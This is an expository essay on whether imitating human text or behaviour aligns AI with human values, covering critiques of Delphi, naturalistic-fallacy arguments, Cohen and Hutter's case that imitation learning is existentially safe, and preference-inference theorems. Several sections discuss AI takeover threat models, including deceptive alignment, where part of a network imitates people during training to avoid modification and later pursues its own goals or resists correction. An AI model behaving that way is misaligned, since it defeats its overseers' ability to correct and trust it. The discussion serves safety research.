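Models that imitate people of the past do so imperfectly, and Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to one does not establish what people of the time believed. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie, one of these models, or a modern model, and guess whether that model would rate contested situations as good, bad or neither. People often think the past was more moral than the present, and this tendency weakened more among those who talked to Talkie.

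A model that perfectly imitated the moral text of 2026 would reproduce whatever errors people now share. Testing it on new examples would not reveal those errors, because the people who label the examples share them. Supporters may answer that the text of 2026 is morally better than that of 1837, and on slavery it plainly is. But Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief almost nobody in one age could escape may look absurd to the next.

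### Mimetic and anchored alignment

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) centers on a distinction between values as ethical principles and values as what people regard as desirable. Observation can establish what people regard as desirable, but Kim and colleagues argue that it cannot establish ethical principles. They say that deriving such principles from observed opinion commits the *naturalistic fallacy*, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. In their formulation, premises can ground a normative conclusion only if at least one of them is normative.

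The phrase "really ground it" rules out a logical trick. "Few people tell the truth" logically implies "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical". This conclusion mentions ethics, but the premise doesn't support that part. Similarly, "70 of 100 annotators call this act wrong" is a premise about annotators. To conclude "the robot ought not to do it", a developer needs a further premise, such as "robots ought not to do what most annotators call wrong".

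Kim and colleagues call alignment *mimetic* if it works by imitating people's preferences, survey answers, moral language or other activity related to values. They call it *anchored* if it ties the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, meaning things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in cases such as a murderer asking where your spouse is. Delphi, which came three years later, fits the mimetic definition.

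Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to watch, and so had supplied a standard of good behaviour themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street, the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people out of its way.

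One reply is to add the premise that machines ought to have human values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they object to the premise. They argue that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would cheat too. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in others.

The objection about cheating is much stronger against copying behaviour than against copying judgements. People who cheat usually condemn cheating, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn to condemn it. The model would also learn which of other people's values they reject, which partly weakens the second objection. I think a more modest objection remains, which is that the added premise is itself a moral claim and its supporters have to defend it as one.

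Imitation can be defended on political grounds. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true ones. A vote is one possible way to do this, and researchers have combined people's answers about self-driving cars using a voting rule that awards points for each ranking. Kim and colleagues respond with a counterexample. In 1838, Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. A model trained on the delegates' votes would minimise its log loss by giving that decision a probability of 0.63. The decision also fails Gabriel's test, because the men it disenfranchised had no say in it, but a developer would need a principle of fairness from outside the voting data to see that.

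Kim and colleagues propose to get such principles from logic. One of them, the generalisation principle, requires that a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Suppose that agent *a* wants an item on display in a shop, C₁(*a*), can get away with stealing it, C₂(*a*), and takes these as reasons to steal it, A(*a*). The plan is ethical only if

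◇ₐ P( C₁(*a*) ∧ C₂(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*( C₁(*x*) ∧ C₂(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*) ) ).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. The theft fails the test because if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install security and *a* could no longer get away with it.

Imitation still supplies facts in this scheme. Whether a driver may push into traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on whether local drivers accept it, which a model of local opinion can predict. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) develop this hybrid in *Taking Principles Seriously*. The hybrid avoids the fourth step of the conflation argument because it uses people's verdicts as evidence when applying principles to decide what is right.

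The principles also have difficulties. A planter who wanted unpaid labour, and whose state allowed slavery, could easily believe that everyone with the same reasons might act on them, since many already did. The generalisation principle alone would not rule out his owning slaves. Another of Kim and colleagues' principles clearly condemns slavery, because it forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. But people have to choose which principles to include, and they usually do so partly by checking what the principles imply about cases such as slavery. Anchored alignment may therefore depend on moral judgements more than its name suggests.

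### Whose average, and why obey it?

Talat and colleagues raise similar objections to Delphi. They argue that a model of this kind can at best give the distribution of verdicts that a poll of the same population would give. Delphi's population was narrow. All of its source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general public. The problem persists in newer models, which overestimate the moral concerns of Western societies and underestimate those of others, according to a study that Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

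Some of Delphi's data did not concern morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. The question "should I do my homework?" can be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. A model that gives each such question a single verdict mixes prudence and custom with morality, much as the second step of the conflation argument predicts.

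Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's morals. A survey can report that people disagree, but a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do. The diversity of opinion that makes a survey better is a source of contradictions in such a system's guidance. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper by Delphi's creators, reports that other researchers soon used Delphi to guide chatbots and learning agents.

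Averaging opinions can work well for factual questions. In 1907, Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true figure. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because moral questions have no answer comparable to the ox's weight, which anyone can check.

People who believe in moral truth will reject that argument, but a simpler one should worry them too. Suppose each guess is the true weight plus an error that everybody shares and an error of the guesser's own. If the individual errors are independent, averaging *n* guesses divides their variance by *n* but leaves the shared error unchanged. Prejudice is often a shared error. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility towards Roma people, which is held by most of the population in some parts of Europe. Recruiting more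 annotators there would give a more precise measure of the prejudice but would not reduce it.

Talat and colleagues' last objection concerns authority. Societies change their moral views through argument, as they did with the abolition of slavery. People who disagree with a law can campaign against it, but they have nobody to persuade when they disagree with Delphi, and the crowdworkers whose answers trained it neither control nor see its new verdicts. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". The objection is strong against a system that decides what people may do. It has less force against a filter whose owner publishes the rules, hears complaints and retrains it, although most of the filter's authority then comes from those procedures and very little from the crowdworkers' averaged answers.

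### Values that may themselves be mistaken

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) question the assumption, made by the critics so far, that people's values would be a good guide if someone could isolate them. They imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true by luck, but the person no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments target all moral values, while others target particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

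This creates a dilemma for imitation learning. If the demonstrators ignore debunking arguments, the model has no good response to copy. If the developer wants demonstrators who respond well, someone has to identify them, and the experts disagree, are often imprecise, and have probably written too little to train a large model reliably. The paper suggests that the best option within imitation learning may be to train the system to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. Overall, it favours giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree.

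Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial. They also find much the same difficulties for inverse reinforcement learning and for learning from human feedback, so the argument is a reason for caution about using human values as a target at all. It gives no reason to prefer another way of learning from people over imitation.

### Are values linguistic concepts?

The most direct reply to the conflation argument is that people may have no set of values separate from what they say. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a self-described speculative essay on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that people have innate drives for things such as food, but acquire most of what they call values from their culture, mainly through language. A child hears many conversations about what is fair or cruel and forms concepts from them, much as a language model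 does from text. The brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to those concepts. This would explain why people contradict themselves, change their values after a conversation, and often act against the values they profess, none of which someone maximising a fixed utility function would do.

On this account, a model trained on the same language should form similar concepts, which the essay predicts will be the easiest part of alignment. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust alignment requires linguistic communication. If this is right, the second step of the conflation argument separates people's values too sharply from their words, and text is a sensible place to look for values.

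Calhoun and the abolitionists shared a concept of cruelty but disagreed about whether slavery was cruel, so learning the concept does not settle whose verdict to copy. The essay also describes a way for errors to get in, which it uses to explain propaganda. When two ideas keep appearing together, the good or bad feeling attached to one spreads to the other. A model trained on text that constantly paired slavery with civilisation would probably learn that association too.

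### Does judgement make things valuable?

Constructivists in ethics hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On a crude version of this view, whatever a society judges right is right for that society. A society's moral judgments could then never be mistaken, but abolitionists would have been wrong wherever they were outnumbered, which few people can accept.

Constructivists usually hold a more careful view. In the version that Dale and Saad discuss, the true moral claims are those that would survive a procedure of fully informed reflection on the moral views people actually hold. On this view, values depend on judgement, and people's present judgements are the right place to start. The fourth step still holds for raw verdicts, because a verdict that would not survive the procedure is a mistake. The view also remains partly open to debunking. If someone believes that wasting food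 is always wrong, and would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, then the belief is false by the constructivist's own standard.

### Asking what people would say after reflection

A developer can also ask the model to predict what the 100 parents would say about giving a feverish child water if they knew that doing so was safe. A good model's answer would fall from 0.8 to nearly zero. The best-known proposal of this kind is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls it the long-standing proposal for defining human values and offers an alternative.

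On this reply, the fourth step is false, because present verdicts are no longer the standard. The third step must also be false in its stronger sense, because the model must be able to predict what the parents would judge if their beliefs changed but their concern for the child stayed the same. I think this is the best of the replies. It fits the fever case well, because one false belief explains the disagreement and everybody agrees on what would correct it.

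Slavery is a harder case because reflection might mean reading more, living among enslaved people, or arguing with abolitionists for a year, and these could lead a planter to different conclusions. The developer has to choose which kind of reflection to use, and that is a moral decision. Training data is also scarce, because people write far more about why reflection supports what they already believe than about changing their minds. A model may learn to predict those justifications instead. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, argues that people have an "ethical compass" that lets them reason their way out of a harmful culture, whereas language models learn from culture and social feedback. Rathje allows that a model might develop something similar, partly because its training text records other people's independent judgements.

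Period models would allow a partial test. A researcher could train one on text from before 1830, ask what people would conclude about slavery after hearing every argument, and compare the answer with later opinion. Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a period model with a 1930 cutoff, could identify the US president of 1936. They also warn that training a period model on answers from modern models brings in modern attitudes, so they restricted their own model's training answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Even if no later text leaked in and the answer matched later opinion, the test would show only that a model can forecast changes in moral opinion, which result from wars, propaganda and the death of older generations as well as from argument.

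## The case that imitating humans is safe even if it does not learn their values

People who defend imitation as a safety measure claim that a system that acts as people do will be roughly as dangerous as people are, even if it has learned nothing about what anyone values. For example, a perfect imitator of Senator Calhoun would defend slavery, and would keep slaves if someone gave it a plantation. But it would not try to wipe out humanity, because Calhoun never did anything of the kind. Defenders can therefore accept most of what critics say about copied prejudices and false beliefs.

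### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider a disaster in which an AI system gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and Cohen and Hutter think very few humans who had it would accept extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it will probably do neither.

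A reinforcement learner clever enough to take over the world may understand that nobody wants it to, and still pick whatever action earns the most reward. Cohen and Hutter accept this point, which is the usual answer to people who expect a clever AI to be safe because it would understand what we want. An imitator picks actions because they resemble what a person would do, so what it learns about people directly affects its choices. On this argument, a more capable imitator should also be a safer one.

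Training makes an imitator resemble people only on average. Suppose that at every step the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to some action that no person would take. This adds about 0.000001 to its average log loss, which is far too little for training to correct, and over a million steps the system has a 63% chance of taking such an action at least once. Usually the action would be something like a garbled word. A takeover would need thousands of inhuman actions that all served the same goal. Independent slips would not share a goal, so something inside the system would have to coordinate them. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter set out to rebut are about such a coordinator, a supposed part of the imitator that takes over its behaviour to pursue its own goals.

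### A planner simpler than a person

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, made one of these arguments in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible learner that imitates their decisions and favours simple explanations will probably learn to plan too. It is unlikely to plan exactly as people do, and a slight difference could be dangerous. Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period, or who can care only so much about any outcome. The learner might infer the same planning process without the limit. Someone saving for twenty years of retirement eventually has enough money, but a planner with no end date can always use more, and more power to protect it.

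Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner's model has to explain all of its data, and nobody in the data pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of achieving it. Even an author who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper behaves quite differently. The learner could model people as acting like people in most situations and planning perfectly in a few, but this is more complicated than modelling them as always acting like people. A dataset of only perfectly planned actions would remove the evidence against the perfect planner, but nobody could assemble one because people can't recognise which actions are perfectly planned.

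Evidence can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the perfect planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human one, so an ideal learner starts out favouring it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that each human action in the data is half as probable under the perfect planner as under the human one. After 100 actions the learner considers the two hypotheses equally probable, and after 200 it favours the human planner by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Language models train on trillions of tokens, which is far more data than the 200 actions in this example.

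Krueger thought this a very good argument, but objected that a neural network does not weigh hypotheses as an ideal learner does. It seems to learn in a series of insights, memorising whatever the latest insight fails to explain. It might therefore learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced algorithm to make a small correction whenever that would improve the fit to the data. Developers can also wait until training ends, since nobody carries out the model's outputs before then. The danger arises mainly if training stops too early, or if the partly trained model finds a way to resist correction. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was, and noted that small errors of imitation may be harmless.

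### Predicting people and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky objects to the word "imitator" because, he argues, predicting what a person will write can take much more intelligence than writing it. His clearest example is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the list started from the texts and only had to compute the hashes. A language model reads each hash first, and could reliably predict the text that follows only by breaking the hash function. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the researchers wrote down what they had measured, while the model has to predict it.

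A model trained on text also learns to predict the errors that people make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man so well that she can play him, errors included, without necessarily being as error-prone as he is. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that a system that became very good at it would probably not think as humans do.

The extra intelligence threatens the safety argument only if it can do something besides predict. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that a system able to simulate a person's reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, this part of the system would then discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends. They reply that a planner needs to be given a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. To imitate someone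 who is planning to manufacture computers, the imitator would give its planner that person's goal and options, such as sending emails and using a bank account. The planner would then produce a plan in the computer's memory, but no email would be sent unless something acted on that plan. Imitating people never requires the system to plan how to use its own memory to affect the world.

Other replies concern how much the training task reveals about the trained model. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games is easy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a model has limited computing power and has to use it where it helps most. The most efficient way to predict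 a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, while random errors are not worth the effort of predicting. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) is a fictional debate in which one character says that deep learning is learning to get from "I spilled something" to finding a sponge, not cracking hashes.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that Yudkowsky shows only that the training task is prediction, but concludes that the models themselves are predictors. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing models with people, who also predict what they will sense next. Few would infer from this that a person is only a predictor.

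Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human. For weaker models, he suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with the answer it reaches by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps of thought. Current assistants often do better when they reason step by step, but developers have rewarded them for reasoning that reaches correct answers, so we can't infer from their success what imitation alone would produce.

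Cohen and Hutter's safety argument requires very good imitation, though Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to the very best predictors. Such a system's outputs could still be those of an ordinary person. But a developer who then trained it with rewards would be starting from abilities far beyond an ordinary person's, and could not rely on its earlier resemblance to people to keep it safe.

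### Four other routes to disaster

Cohen and Hutter answer four more arguments, one of which they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. According to this argument, good prediction requires some part of the system to decide what to think about, and that part might seize the world's resources to achieve its goal of accurate prediction. They reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation that ends once the prediction is made, so the simplest theory it could form of its own situation would leave out any influence on the outside world.

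Christiano describes a stranger scenario, which he considers possible but not likely. A predictor might adopt the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will eventually insert well-timed errors to gain influence here. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings add nothing to the explanation, because if the beings choose a world from some range and broadcast it, it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world in that range.

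The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that concludes it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts out the story. But human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation of such a story would not contain a working plan.

The last argument adapts work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, part of a network has its own goals, imitates people well during training so that training will not change it, and pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that during training this part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating. They remark that "a rock could do that", and expect training to put the wasted parameters to better use. They also say that their objection is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

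### People with power nobody has had

Cohen and Hutter rely on what humans have and have not done, but no human has ever been able to take control of everyone else. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, raised this problem in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their preprint. He wrote that there is "zero data" on what a person would do with that ability, and he thinks some people would certainly choose to rule the rest. He still agrees that imitators are probably safe because imitation is unlikely to give them enormous power, but he considers this a poor foundation for a long-term safety strategy.

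Vasco Grilo, who posted the preprint in 2024, replied that most people don't want that much power. Someone who receives $10 million can live very well by investing it, and has little reason to take great risks for $10 trillion. People also tend to acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden gain as out of character. Barnett answered that gradual gains reflect what people are able to do rather than what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without others' consent, provided they could keep it.

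Barnett is right that the historical record gives little evidence of what people wish. The other half of Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger, because nearly everyone has family or friends whom they want to stay alive. But that wish protects only against extinction, since a tyrant who kept everyone alive would satisfy it.

Running many imitators also makes it more likely that at least one will try to seize power. Suppose one person in a hundred would seize power if offered it, and a developer gives the same opportunity to 1,000 independent imitations of randomly chosen people. The chance that none of them takes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The others might stop any that tried, as people often stop would-be tyrants, and Grilo expects many AI systems to limit one another in this way. They would do so less reliably if they were all copies of one person. Ten thousand copies working at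 ten times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in a year. Even if each action looks human on its own, there is no record of what a person does in that position.

The choice of person matters too. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, objected in the same discussion that some people actively want mass death, such as religious terrorists and certain radical environmentalists. Grilo replied that such people will not be able to afford to train the most powerful models, and that far fewer would cause human extinction than call for it. The second point is reasonable, but the first is incomplete, because a user does not need to train a model to get an imitation of a terrorist. Giving an existing base model the opening paragraphs of a manifesto may be enough.

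### Can an imitator do better than its source?

A safe system is of little use if developers have good reason to build something else. Leike and colleagues doubted in 2018 that imitation could compete with other methods in the long run, because systems that imitate people rarely do much better than the people they copy. Those that did beat people typically did the same things faster and more consistently.

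They also suspected that some of the most important thinking leaves little trace in what people do. Someone may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a completely different one, and a record of their actions would not show where the idea came from. They nonetheless thought that imitators might work as research assistants and help develop better alignment methods, which would make imitation a "stepping stone".

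A model can know more than its demonstrators and still produce what they would have produced, so the idea of a ceiling is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, though the two seem to conflict. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses the same reasoning as Yudkowsky against the common belief that a language model can be no smarter than the smartest person whose text it learned from. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called titotal imagined a future model trained on every human chess game and no computer games. It might understand the world champion's psychology brilliantly, but it would still play human chess and lose badly to a program built to win.

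Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, suggested a way around this. If each record in the training data states who won before it lists the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue. Shlomi thought a good enough model would then play at a superhuman level. A small calculation suggests that the gain may be modest. Suppose that in some position people find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of the games in which they do, while the ordinary move wins 50%. Among the games that White won, the share with the brilliant move is

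(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8%.

The label nearly doubles the chance of the brilliant move, but an accurate model would still play the ordinary one 98 times in 100. It would have learned what happens in games that White wins, and Black lost many of those through mistakes.

Defenders of imitation see its limit to human ability as part of its appeal, because a system that stays within what people do cannot surprise anyone with a superhuman plan. It can still be useful because many copies can run at high speed. One proposal is to record everything a group of cooperative people type while living in a house with a computer, train a model to imitate them, and run many fast copies to help prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. A critic objected that dangerous AI would probably be built first, because it could work with a rough model of people, whereas an imitator needs an accurate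 one to be safe. The proposer replied that an AI could not outwit humanity without a detailed model of how people think strategically, which may make the two about equally hard to build.

### Learning beyond the training data

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation has a deeper limitation. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the competence of current language models largely to imitation, and that of human brains entirely to reinforcement learning. In 2026 Byrnes argued that an imitator cannot learn to *keep* learning as people do. A group of scientists sealed off from the world for a hundred years would develop entirely new fields of knowledge, but Byrnes does not believe that a group of today's language models could, however much text they could process at once.

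Byrnes's main example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting from random moves. A developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a million steps of this process to predict the next move, then freezes its parameters and lets it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the play in its training data but not to keep improving as the original program would. The original improves because each step changes its parameters, and later changes build on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to simulate millions of such changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the one it was trained to imitate.

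Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that appears in its training data. He thinks it cannot imitate the process of learning well enough to simulate Joe working through a field that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed could not make progress in the subject, even if it were given the textbooks. Each sentence would connect concepts that were missing from its training data, and reading the books would not change its parameters.

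Adding another learning process could solve this problem, but the system would no longer be a pure imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. A system doing open-ended research similarly needs a way to decide which new ideas are worth keeping. Byrnes expects that this will amount to an objective the system pursues, and that human text will influence the system less as it learns more from that objective. Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer apply.

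Several people disputed this in the discussion under Byrnes's post. One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself. In a single pass, a transformer can take only as many successive steps as it has layers, but when it writes a word and reads it back, the result of the last layer becomes available to the first. A model might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its own way of reading, and build on that. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the textbook, and that the model reads them with the same parameters each time. The commenter thought that reward training could teach a model to write notes it can use. This may well be right, but it relies on reward training, so pure imitation might not be enough.

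Others blamed the transformer. A network that carries a large, changing memory from step to step could in principle imitate another system's learning. One reader trained a small network of this kind to copy a simple algorithm that learns which of several options gives the most reward. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. Byrnes accepts the principle but doubts that it would work at a useful scale. Larger experiments have not persuaded him, because he knows of none in which the student finds a better strategy than any its teacher showed it. He compares the students to someone who watches a friend defeat a difficult opponent in a video game and then does it in two tries. That person has learned to win one fight but may be no better at working out how to win others.

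The reply that would most help the safety argument came in an earlier exchange, from a researcher who proposed training a system only by imitation, but over much longer periods. The system would learn new things because people do, and in the same way. Byrnes responded with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. He is confident that a model trained on AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, at a rating of 2,500, could not continue alone to 3,500. A player with that rating would be expected to take more than 99% of the points against the grandmaster. The researcher agreed that today's methods would fail, but thought that future ones could succeed if the model could play as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

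The achievements of current AI systems cannot settle this dispute, because developers train these systems with rewards as well as by imitation. A fairer test would be to take a model trained only on old text, give it a textbook on a science developed later, and see how much of it the model can learn. The models of this kind that historians use are a start, though a small model's failure would prove little. A system might also be valuable without inventing whole fields. One of Byrnes's critics argued that AI research still offers many improvements that require few new concepts.

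### What the position concedes

Cohen and Hutter claim safety only for systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They believe that AI systems trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning could well cause human extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators. Most of today's AI products fall between these two kinds of system. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners penalized for departing from a predictive base model, a constraint that has weaknesses. The safety argument therefore applies much better to a base model than to the assistant a company builds from it.

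On this position, even a pure imitator will resemble people but behave no better than they do. An imitator of people who sometimes cheat will sometimes cheat too. Societies survive cheating because they have courts, rivals and successors, and because each person can do only so much damage before someone notices. Researchers have proved bounds for imitators that ask a person for help when they are unsure, but asking does not improve that person's judgment. A developer who wants a system to be more honest or fairer than its demonstrators still needs a way to tell which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

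## Can human mistakes be told apart from human values?

In 2015, Christiano asked whether a developer could find any reasonable account of roughly what a person wants, given an enormous lookup table of what that person would do and say after every possible sequence of observations. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual difficulties of too little data and too little computing power. He still considered the problem wide open.

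Even a perfect predictive model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would have done, mistakes included, so researchers can't rely on their usual preference for the model that predicts best. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify the mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". A simple error model is good enough for driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally, but he doubts that one would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. There may not even be a principled way to separate mistakes from values. The most likely answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

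### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, π. In their model, a hidden reward function *R* and a hidden planner *p* produce this policy. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π, and the observer has to choose among the pairs that fit.

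Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, a woman who spends her evenings looking after her sick father might value his health, or money, or his suffering, and for each of these there is a planner that produces exactly the same behavior.

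Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but those are less serious. An observer can't tell a set of rewards from the same rewards doubled, but this is harmless because the best behaviour is the same for both. Some ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments. More observation can't separate mistakes from values, because the policy π already specifies what the person does in every situation.

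The potential cost of choosing the wrong reward function is large. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

Whatever policy π the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible regret. The person's behaviour rules out neither a reward function *R* nor its negative, −*R*. Suppose that under *R* the best policy scores 10, the worst scores −10 and the machine scores 4, so its regret is 6. Under −*R* the best score is again 10, but the machine scores −4, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to the difference between the best and worst scores, which is 20 here, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.

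### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they deal with it by choosing a simple one. The paper's main result is that favoring simple pairs does not rule out even a planner that ignores what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd pairs that fit the person's behavior and have short programs.

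- **An indifferent planner with zero reward, (*p*_π, 0).** The planner returns π whatever it receives. On this account, the person values nothing.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did, (*p*_g, *R*_π).** *R*_π gives 1 to the action the person takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants everything they do and never makes a mistake.
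- **The exact negative of the greedy pair, (−*p*_g, −*R*_π).** The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the lowest reward. The person hates everything they do and fails every time.

A machine would behave quite differently depending on which of these reward functions it maximized. With zero reward, it would have no reason to prefer any action over another. With *R*_π, it would copy the person, so the greedy pair amounts to imitation learning. With −*R*_π, it would do anything except what the person would do.

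All three have short programs because they are easy to build from any other pair that fits. Given a program that produces the person's true planner and true reward function, one more instruction applies the planner to the reward function and gives π. A few more lines build a planner that outputs π whatever its input and pair it with a reward of zero. The programs for the absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. Flipping signs also adds very little code. If (*p*, *R*) fits, then so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

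The true pair is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A realistic planner has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' values would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. Two observers who knew everything about the buyers' behaviour could still disagree about that.

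These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer. The theorems therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as flipping a sign in a short program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A developer couldn't exploit this gap in the formal argument, because designing the special language would require already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π itself.

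### One verdict and three readings

The problem described by the theorems also arises with ordinary moral judgements. Suppose Nora is asked about an oxygen line keeping one hospital patient alive. If a technician moves the line to another room, that patient will die and two others will live. If the technician leaves it alone, the two will die. Nora condemns moving the line and excuses leaving it. She gives the same verdict when there are three or four patients in the other room, but approves of moving the line once there are five.

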